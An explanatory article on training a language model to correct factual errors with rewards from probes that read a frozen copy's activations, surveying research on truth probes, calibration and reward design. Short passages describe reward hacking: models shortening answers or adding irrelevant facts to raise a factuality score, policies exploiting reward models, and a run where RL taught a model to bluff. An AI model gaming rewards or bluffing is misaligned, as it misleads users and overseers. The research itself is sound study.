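# Training a Language Model to Avoid Factual Errors with Rewards from a Frozen Model's Internal Probes

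## Factual errors, probes and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from a frozen model's internal probes trains a language model to make fewer factual errors. A factual error, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, is a specific claim that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported. Suppose a user asks for a short biography and the model gives Person A's year of birth as 2004, when the true year is around 1980. A second copy of the same model, whose weights stay fixed, processes that sentence. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the numbers the copy computes as it does so and returns a high probability that the year is false. The first model must then address the year in a sentence or two, and it writes that Person A was born between 1979 and 1981, not in 2004. Another probe, also reading the frozen copy, gives this correction a high score, and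 the training procedure adjusts the first model's weights to make similar corrections more likely.

The birth date is a toy example from the instructions that Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) give their model in *Features as Rewards*. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), is the main demonstration of the idea. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. The model's real errors are much like the toy one. In one test answer, the trained model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens's purchase of Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005, but the Commission blocked that merger in 2019. After a probe flagged the claim, the model added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should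 double-check the source. This is a retraction, which withdraws a claim without supplying the right one, and the external grader (Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search) accepted it.

### Activations, probes and rewards

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector of numbers per token and outputs a revised vector. These vectors are the model's activations. Gemma-3-12B-IT has 48 layers, and the RLFR probes read activations from layer 20, or from layers 20 and 30 together.

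A probe is a small classifier that has learned to predict a property, such as whether a claim is false, from activations. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes the usual kind, which is linear. It multiplies the activation vector h by a vector of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p(false) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Researchers have used such probes to recover grammatical structure and sentiment as well as factual knowledge. RLFR's probes are somewhat larger, because whether "2005" is an error depends on the words around it. They learn which tokens to weigh most heavily before making a prediction.

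The other half of the method is reinforcement learning. A model produces an output, a function assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible output its probability for a given prompt. In RLFR, the policy starts as an exact copy of the frozen model, whose weights never change. During training, the probes run on the frozen model's activations.

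What moves the weights is the advantage: the reward of one output compared with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. In the form that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use, it is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

Suppose the model writes four corrections of one wrong date, and they receive rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.4 gives advantages of +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2, so the first correction becomes more likely and the last two less likely. RLFR draws 32 candidates for each flagged claim. Because only differences in reward affect training, the model can't learn to prefer one answer over another if both receive the same reward. *TruthRL* (2025), a scheme for training models to answer truthfully, gives a reward of 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a false answer, so the admission has the larger advantage.

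Reward alone would let the model drift into odd text that happens to score well. A KL penalty holds it back (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the whole objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π_ref a reference model such as the one that training started from, and β the price of moving away from it. RLFR sets β at 0.02.

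### Measuring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false claim higher than a randomly chosen true one. If a probe gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three true claims scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the false claim scores higher in five of the six possible false-true pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out text, the RLFR probe that classifies claims reached 0.94.

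A probe can rank claims well without being well calibrated. It is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 70 of 100 claims with scores near 0.7 are false. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order is the same, but it ruins the calibration, since the same 100 claims now score about 0.35 and 70 of them are still false. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which examines when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, reports a similar case. In one run that ended with no honest answers, a probe from before the training classified only 50.8 per cent of cases correctly, about the same as chance, yet had an AUC of 0.916. The ranking was largely intact, but the cut-off between the two classes no longer worked. Ranking matters more for a reward that compares outputs within a group. Calibration matters for deciding which claims to flag, which RLFR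 does at a fixed score of 0.7. Prasad and colleagues report that their probes are well calibrated.

### Why long factual answers are hard to reward

Reinforcement learning has made its clearest gains in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick and easy. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable by program whenever possible. When a program can't check the output, developers use a judge, either a person or another language model that reads the output, or a learned reward model, a network trained on past judgements to predict new ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a system that combines rule-based checkers for logic and code, model judges for science questions,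 a learned reward model that compares answers with a fixed reference, and a judge with a rubric for research reports.

None of these works well for long factual answers. In the data that Prasad and colleagues collected, an average answer from Gemma contained about 65 checkable claims, including names, dates, figures and citations. Their grader found about 42 of these supported and 15 unsupported, and could not settle the other 8. A simple program can't make these judgments, and each may need its own web search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that earlier fact-checking systems make between about 16 and 107 searches per answer. The original version of VeriScore, one of those systems, takes about two minutes per answer, according to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Reinforcement learning needs millions of verdicts. RLFR used nearly 12 million over 360 training steps, at 32,768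 corrections and retractions per step.

Leaving out the search saves money but makes the verdicts unreliable. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model judge accepts an unsupported claim. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69 per cent of such claims on one benchmark and 42 per cent on another, while the far smaller Qwen3-8B accepted about 90 per cent on both. Training Qwen3-8B to search reduced its rates to 42 and 36 per cent, a large improvement that still lets many errors through.

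A model can also learn to increase such a reward without giving better answers. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded only the share of claims that were correct, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because a single safe fact scores as high as fifty correct ones. When they rewarded detail as well, the model could still score well by adding irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in their early experiments replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They had to add a third term to the reward, for relevance.

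Search-backed rewards do work, though, given enough engineering. The same group cut VeriScore's running time from two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Chen, Asai and colleagues warn that retrieval and verification can easily become the bottleneck of training. They fetched web pages for each prompt in advance, used a language model to look for contradictions in a single pass, and reported 39.3 per cent fewer factual errors in long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a learned reward model for truthfulness. The trained verifier in *EAVer* needs only about three searches per answer. The obstacle is therefore the time and resources that checking takes, and a fair comparison would test the probe against these methods as well as against a separate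 search for every claim.

A probe is a kind of learned reward model. The grader uses search to label a large set of examples once, and the probe learns to predict those labels from the frozen model's activations. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe then costs about a ninetieth as much as the grader per rewarded intervention (an intervention is the short passage in which the model maintains, corrects or retracts a flagged claim). A probe is smaller than an ordinary reward model and takes activations as input instead of text. An ordinary reward model is generally a language model, flexible enough to fit its limited training data with many rules, some of which fail on new text in ways that a policy can exploit. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe can fit the data with fewer rules, and that it needs less data because the frozen model has already computed the relevant features.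 Earlier methods also computed scores from activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, SWIFT, which uses a model's activations to pick the best of several candidate outputs.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the method rests on four premises.

1. A model's activations carry information about factual accuracy that its text does not use.
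2. A probe can read that information on new text.
3. Rewarding the probe's score makes answers more accurate and does not merely raise the score.
4. The gain stays in the trained model when the probes are removed.

The first premise is that a model may not put into words what it has already computed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account with the same title as the paper, suggests three possible reasons. The model may not be treating the task as one of accurate recall, since users also ask for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may be only weakly connected to the part that writes the claim. Prasad and colleagues also provide some direct evidence for the premise. For each error that the probes had caught, they drew 256 interventions from the original Gemma and selected one, either by probe score or by grades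 that Gemma itself gave in writing. Selection by probe score resolved about 34 per cent of the errors, and selection by written grades resolved about 22 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the probes' training, since they had learned from hundreds of thousands of the grader's verdicts and Gemma's written grades drew on none.

*Correctness Is a Direction* cites earlier work that counts against the second premise. That work found that probes for truthfulness transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail across dissimilar ones. RLFR's AUC of 0.94 was measured on held-out answers to the same family of prompts that supplied the training data. During reinforcement learning, the probe scores text from a model that keeps changing, so the text may become less and less like the probe's training examples.

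The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, from tests of model judges that apply rubrics, that training is robust to some error in the reward. But a consistent bias is a bigger problem than scattered errors. If a probe scored every confident-sounding correction highly, the model would learn to sound confident. Because the probe runs on a frozen copy, the trained model cannot raise its score by rearranging its own activations. It has to change its words, though some false wording may still score well.

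Whether the method trains a model or only supervises one depends on the fourth premise. RLFR's headline figure of 58 per cent fewer factual errors comes from a system in which the probes still flag claims and the model still corrects them. In the trained model's ordinary answers, with no probe in use, errors fall by 10 per cent.

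## What a model's activations reveal about whether a claim is true

The first premise is that a model's activations carry information about accuracy that its text does not use. This idea grew out of work published in 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and animals, through the models OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and recorded the activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their probe as a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about a single topic.

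Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, later fitted the same kind of network to Llama 3.1 8B and measured an AUC of at least 0.96 on these sentences. But they got an equally high AUC without a probe, by asking the model whether each sentence was true and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Activations add little to the model's output on sentences this simple, so the premise has to be supported with evidence from a model's own mistakes.

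In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the mark. The results depended heavily on which token's activations the probe used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the important token is "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer itself. The best score computed from the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75. The margin was narrower for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the output probabilities.

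They then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. The gain was slight where the model usually answered correctly, but it reached 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally answered correctly. This directly supports the premise, because the model usually gave a different answer even though it could produce the correct one and the activations could be used to identify it.

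The same probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset generally beat chance on the others, but the lowest output score among the answer's tokens, which needs no training, did about as well. The comparison with chance was also generous, because Orgad and colleagues counted a probe as a success even if it ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Transfer held up mainly between similar tasks, which matches the pattern noted earlier. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Poor transfer between tasks is a tolerable limit for a method confined to factual recall.

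### False claims in long answers

A long answer mixes many true and false claims, unlike a trivia answer, which makes only one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to pick out false names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the claims, and the probes learned to predict the label at every token. A claim's score is the highest score the probes give any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

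On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Training small adapters inside the model's layers along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers differ, reached 0.71. On medical questions from a dataset outside the probes' training data, the linear probe stayed at 0.87 and semantic entropy fell to 0.60. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, so the cheaper short-answer data could not replace long answers in training.

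These figures are good for research but weak for practical use. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the true claims, the better probe caught 72 per cent of the false ones. The AUC also measures how well a probe agrees with the labels, which were imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged claims.

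Probes with adapters detected errors in other models' text almost as well as in their own model's text, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC. The signal therefore arises when a model processes a claim, whichever model wrote it. RLFR depends on this because it uses a frozen model to score what the trained model writes.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

A probe that catches a wrong date may have no access to the right one. It may register only that the model is unsure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test, which compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question. For a question q, they define the model's knowledge under a scoring function S as

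K(q) = (1/|Ω|) · Σ 1[ S(q, a) > S(q, ã) ]

where Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã, and 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. K is thus the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

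One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers form eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs (K = 0.375), asking the model to verify each answer did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight. But the probe scored even the correct answers low, with 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

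Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

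The gains in accuracy are smaller. Selecting the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and for Gemma only from 22.7 to 23.7. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, the average rose to 32.0 per cent. A probe can select only from the answers it is given. Reinforcement learning is limited in the same way, because it can reward a correction only if the model sometimes writes it.

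### Truth, confidence, familiarity or wording

A probe may succeed by detecting whether a claim is true, or by detecting the model's confidence, the subject's familiarity, or phrasing that tends to accompany errors. The last three are correlated with truth strongly enough to produce a high AUC, but the correlation breaks down when the model confidently states a common misconception or gets an obscure fact right.

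| What the probe reads | Confident misconception (false) | Obscure fact (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Flags it, correctly | Passes it, correctly |
| The model's confidence | Passes it, wrongly | Flags it, wrongly, if the model was unsure |
| Familiarity with the subject | Passes it, wrongly | Flags it, wrongly |
| Wording | Passes it if the phrasing is typical of true claims | Flags it if the phrasing is typical of errors |

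The evidence on misconceptions is mostly unfavourable. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in the training text, and the same association can also produce true sentences. To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction shifted. They classed an error as driven by association if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with AUCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on Llama, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not depend on the subject.

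They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. Probes could identify the questions on which a model's guesses varied widely (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but had trouble identifying those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

A probe will miss many confident errors but catch some, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that activations never mark one. "BMW" was a confident error, driven by an association with "B58", and the probe ranked it second from last. Haller and colleagues also trained and tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and reached an AUC of at least 0.75, though Llama may not share every misconception in the set.

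This matters more when people ask about popular subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 14 per cent of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects were association-driven errors, which probes struggle to detect, and 34 per cent were other errors. Association-driven errors therefore made up about three in ten errors on the most popular subjects, but almost none on the least popular.

Obscure facts pose the opposite problem. For the least popular subjects, 95 per cent of the answers were wrong, so a probe that flagged every claim about them would usually be right. Training therefore strongly favours a probe that detects unfamiliar subjects rather than false claims, and such a probe would wrongly flag the occasional true claim. Obeso and colleagues found a hint of this problem. Their probes performed worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models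 stated true facts that the smaller detector could not confirm.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the probe's results, though, because every candidate answer in the Volvo example concerns the same bus and the probe still ranked the right ones first. A model may therefore weakly encode an obscure fact, and a probe may detect it. If the model guessed, the probe has nothing to detect. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a true statement with no basis in the training data as a "procedural hallucination". A probe has no grounds to pass such a claim, but a grader that searches the web would pass it.

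Wording is the easiest explanation to test, because a classifier can use the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran this test on the datasets of Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a single linear direction separates true statements from false ones. On most of the datasets, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording classifier scored 0.49.

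Other transfers failed. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe, trained on "larger than" statements, scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements, far below chance. It behaved as if it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger rather than whether the sentence was true. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.55. Short, uniform sentences also give a probe few stylistic cues to exploit. A long answer full of invented citations may give it more, so this result does not rule out that probes on long answers rely on style.

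### Whether a probe's output is a belief

Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's "belief", meaning its uncertainty about whether a claim is true. They argue that learning the distribution of its training text encourages a model to represent the hidden variables that produced the text. Truth is plausibly one of these variables. What people commonly say is another, and the two differ when a claim is a common misconception.

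The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected early to this kind of language. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. A signal that marks "Paris is not in France" as true is a poor candidate for a belief. *Truth is Universal* reports that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic works on both kinds for other topics. Haller and colleagues found that a probe retrained on negated sentences did as well as before. The failure came from the probe and its training data, and the activations still contained the information.

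That reply does not apply to the other changes Haller and colleagues made. They added typos, reversed the word order and translated sentences into French and Spanish, and each time trained a new probe on the altered text. The AUC still fell, and in general it fell further as the wording became less probable to the model. This suggests that the representation of truth itself depends on familiar phrasing. The result is less worrying for RLFR, because the frozen model reads fluent text from a closely related model, and that text rarely contains typos. The decline also varied widely between models. It was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B, a smaller model from the same family as the one used in RLFR.

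A change of domain can make probes even less reliable. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. But they barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when a model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did no better when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements.

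Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that broad and narrow truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture. They could predict transfer between two probes with weights w_A and w_B from a modified cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

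Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the measure gives little weight to directions in which they hardly vary. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. A probe's failure in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that the activations there lack a truth signal, though that probe is still unreliable in that domain.

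Levinstein and Herrmann's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets out four conditions for calling a representation a belief. The representation should be accurate, cohere across related statements, work uniformly across domains, and affect what the model does. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Probes for factual errors meet the accuracy condition within their domain and the uniformity condition only partly, so calling what they detect a belief goes beyond the evidence. A probe used as a reward does not need to detect a belief, but it must rank interventions correctly on the kind of text that training produces.

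### Why the model might not use the signal

If a belief should affect behaviour, a model whose activations distinguish true claims from false ones might be expected to stop writing the false ones. This is the puzzle from the first premise. Some of Goodfire's three explanations for it, listed earlier, are better supported than others.

The model may make factual errors because it does not take the request to be for accurate recall. If that is right, a cue in the text should help without any training. Prasad and colleagues report that placing the original Gemma's own interventions inside its answers reduced factual errors by 24.9 per cent through the influence on later text alone. The interventions may have signalled that accuracy mattered, but they may also have stopped early errors from leading to later ones. The figure does not separate these two effects, but inserting corrections on an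 unrelated subject would.

Another explanation is that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, rewards fluent confidence. The run from *Honesty Is a Race* described earlier shows that this can happen, since the model stopped giving honest answers although a probe could still rank the cases. Ying and colleagues found that post-training also rearranges the signal. Probes trained on factual types of truth detected flattering answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the raw Llama 70B and 0.62 in the assistant version, though flattery is a different failure from inventing a fact such as a date. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues found error signals in raw models too, and those models also make the errors.

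The last explanation is that the mechanism for checking a fact is only weakly connected to the mechanism for stating one. The best evidence comes from experiments that alter activations directly. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along truth directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The broadest truth signal may therefore have little influence on what the model writes, while narrower ones have some. Other evidence also points to some connection. Obeso and colleagues cite work showing that features for whether a model recognises an entity affect whether it answers or abstains. They also noticed, in a few informal cases, that training adapters to detect errors made the model more cautious in its own writing.

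Timing is a simpler reason, and it is compatible with all three. Orgad and colleagues found that the error signal is strong just after the question, weakens as the response proceeds, and peaks at the answer. By then the model has written the answer and can't delete it, so it can only use the clearest evidence of an error to write a correction afterwards. Ordinary text seldom includes such corrections, but RLFR trains the model to write them.

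## How the probes are trained

RLFR's probes learn from claims labelled true or false, and from labelled attempts to correct or retract the false ones. To make these examples, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write long answers, used the grader to check the claims in those answers on the web, and then had Gemma respond to the claims that failed.

### From prompts to labelled claims

The prompts come from LongFact++, which Obeso and colleagues built to draw out answers full of names, dates and figures. It expands LongFact, an earlier set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, about tenfold by adding questions on technical topics, famous people, court cases and published research. One prompt is a request for the technical specifications of the F-22 Raptor's engines. RLFR used 20,040 of these prompts for training, 1,024 for validation and another 999 for the final test. Citations and legal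 questions make up about a tenth of the training prompts but half of the test prompts, so half the test covers subjects on which the probes had fewer examples.

Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible. This gives the grader more claims to check and discourages Gemma from hedging. The error rates therefore come from prompts that push for specifics, and ordinary conversation may produce fewer errors.

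Gemma answered each prompt four times. Some requests to the grader failed, which left 76,849 of the 84,256 answers. The grader first copied out every span that someone could in principle verify, erring on the side of too many. It then searched the web and labelled each claim as supported, not supported or undecided. To count as supported, a claim had to be correct in its context as well as real. For example, the grader's instructions include a sentence that calls Clifford, the giant dog of the children's books, "a small, red dog", where the word "red" is supported but the whole sentence is not.

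The grader checked each claim twice, and a claim counted as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Of about 4.97 million claims, 65.5 per cent were supported, 22.9 per cent were not supported and 11.6 per cent were undecided. Grading took roughly a million requests with web search, each covering at most ten claims.

Checking twice removes the grader's inconsistent verdicts but not its consistent mistakes, because both checks use the same model and instructions. Obeso and colleagues compared labels from their similar pipeline with a human annotator's on only 50 claims, and the annotator agreed with 84 per cent of them. Goodfire's team checked more than 500 examples from their own pipeline by hand, using independent web searches, but they give no error rate.

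### Labelling corrections and retractions

The 1.14 million unsupported claims then went back to Gemma, which was told that a student had written the answer and that another grader had flagged one claim as possibly false. Without web access, Gemma had to choose one of three actions: maintain the claim if certain it was true, correct it if it knew the right answer, or retract it if unsure. It also had to write a short continuation of the answer that dealt only with that claim.

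Gemma corrected 47.7 per cent of the claims, maintained 39.5 per cent and retracted 12.8 per cent. All of these claims had failed the web check, so every decision to maintain one counts as wrong in the labelling. The grader used web search again to judge the corrections and retractions.

| Gemma's action | Grader's label | Meaning | Share of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fixed | Resolves the error and adds no new one | 14.7% |
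| Correct | New incorrect | Resolves the error but adds a new one | 3.1% |
| Correct | Failed fix | Tries to replace the claim but leaves the error or gives a wrong replacement | 72.9% |
| Correct | Retracted | Admits the error without replacing the claim | 5.2% |
| Correct | Incorrect maintain | Defends the original claim | 4.2% |
| Retract | Correct retract | Withdraws the part that is wrong | 69.4% |
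| Retract | Incorrect retract | Withdraws the wrong part, or is too vague | 30.0% |
| Retract | Not a retraction | Continues the error or is unreadable | 0.5% |

Retractions succeed far more often than corrections because corrections require finding the right fact as well as identifying the error. Since Gemma seldom retracted, it successfully retracted or corrected only about 15 per cent of the unsupported claims.

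A retraction can still be wrong if it withdraws too much. In the final evaluation, which used the same labels, the trained model cited the paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, with the wrong conference and authors. It then wrote that it did not recognise the algorithm. The grader marked this as an incorrect retraction because the algorithm exists.

A correction fails if it leaves a false premise in place, but it may be much vaguer than the claim it replaces. The grader's instructions give the example of an invented physicist who "has been instrumental" in some research. Changing this to say that he was part of a team is a failed fix, because he still does not exist. In the evaluation, the trained model cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, then wrote that no such book exists and that Valiant had presented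 his main ideas in research papers. The grader marked this as fixed, although a reader who wanted a reference still has none. A probe trained on such labels learns that a true generality can count as a successful correction.

### The four probes

All four probes learn from the activations of the original Gemma, the same model that later serves as the frozen model.

| Probe | What it reads | Layers | What it predicts | Type of network |
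|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | The answer, token by token | 20 | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Transformer with four layers |
| Classification | One claim | 20 and 30 | Whether the claim is unsupported | Attention probe, 16 heads |
| Correction | One correction | 20 | Which of the five correction labels applies | Attention probe, 32 heads |
| Retraction | One retraction | 20 and 30 | Which of the three retraction labels applies | Attention probe, 8 heads |

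The localization probe finds claims in place of the grader. It is a tiny transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it uses only earlier tokens, so it can run while the model is still generating text. The classification probe then estimates whether each claim is false. The correction and retraction probes score the model's response, and those scores supply the reward.

An attention probe turns the activations of many tokens into one prediction. It first decides how much weight to give each token, then takes a weighted sum, and then makes its prediction from that sum. For a probe with one head, and leaving out a step that rescales the activations, the formula is

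p(false) = σ( w · Σ_t a_t V h_t ), with a_t = exp(q · K h_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · K h_s / √d)

Here h_t is the activation vector at token t, and a_t is that token's weight. The matrices K and V and the vectors q and w are learned, and d is the length of q. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A head is one such set of weights, and a probe with 16 heads computes 16 weighted sums and combines them. A probe that uses two layers takes in each token's activation vector from both and can weight the two vectors differently.

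Suppose a claim has three tokens, "merger", "in" and "2005", which contribute 0.2, −0.8 and 3.0 to the prediction. With equal weights, the average is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69, just below RLFR's threshold of 0.7. If the probe learns to give "2005" a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens 0.1 each, the weighted sum is 2.34 and the probability is 0.91. Obeso and colleagues instead use the highest token score. They began training by pushing up the score of every token in a false claim, then gradually shifted to requiring only one high score.

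Prasad and colleagues call their method learning from "feature" rewards, but their probes differ from what is usually called a feature. In neural network research, the word often means a single direction in the space of activations, which a linear probe can read, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few units from a large set. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino compared these two simpler tools on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The best single unit separated entities the model knew from ones it did not with an AUC of 0.814, and a linear probe reached 0.887, a difference that could be due to chance. The task differs from RLFR's, so these figures can't be compared directly with RLFR's 0.94.

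RLFR's classification probe is much more flexible than either tool. Its K and V matrices contain millions of weights, and it trains on millions of labelled claims. It can combine several cues, so it may compute part of the distinction between true and false claims itself instead of reading off a result that Gemma has already computed. This flexibility makes the probe a weaker guide to how Gemma represents truth, and it weakens the argument that a small probe has few rules for a policy to exploit.

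Maps of the attention weights give a rough idea of what the reward probes use. The probes put much of their weight on names and on words that express relations, and in one failed correction more of it fell on punctuation. The maps don't show which property of those tokens a probe has learned to detect.

Training also had to deal with uneven labels. Successful corrections are rare, so Prasad and colleagues counted each one twice as heavily in training. Successful retractions are common, so they gave these half the usual weight. If the true probability of success is p and the weight is m, a probe that minimises the weighted error gives a score of

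m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

A correction with a 15 per cent chance of success would thus score about 26 per cent, and a retraction with a 69 per cent chance would score about 53 per cent. Candidates keep their order within each type, but their scores no longer equal their chances of success.

### Accuracy in validation and in use

The classification probe's AUC of 0.94 comes from validation, where the task was easier than in use. Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended, and the activations came from the original Gemma. In use, the localization probe has to find the claims, and both probes read the trained model's activations so that they can run as it writes. A working system also needs a threshold, which the AUC does not depend on.

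Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the system flags. At the system's threshold of 0.7, precision is 0.88 and recall is 0.61 when the interventions are left out of the answer. When the model inserts them and continues writing, precision is 0.85 and recall is 0.56.

In the first case, the trained model's average test answer contains about 16 false claims, of which the probes catch nine or ten. They also wrongly flag about one of the more than 40 claims that are true or undecided, a rate below 3 per cent. Obeso and colleagues' better probe caught 72 per cent of false claims, but its rate of wrong flags was 10 per cent. The two systems used different models and labels, but the comparison suggests that RLFR's threshold is cautious. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also flag more true claims. Goodfire's team did not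 tune the threshold for the evaluation.

Reinforcement learning barely changed how well RLFR's probes detected false claims, although it had made the threshold useless for the probe in *Honesty Is a Race*. On the original Gemma's answers to the same test prompts, RLFR's probes caught about 62 per cent of the false claims with a precision of about 0.90, nearly the same as after training. Most of the false claims they miss after training are therefore due to the limits of the probes and the choice of threshold, and only a few to changes in the model.

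The probes' recall limits the whole method, because the model writes no intervention for a false claim that the probes miss. That claim earns no reward during training, and in use it stays in the answer. Probes with a lower AUC but better recall at the chosen threshold could therefore be more useful than probes with a higher AUC but worse recall.

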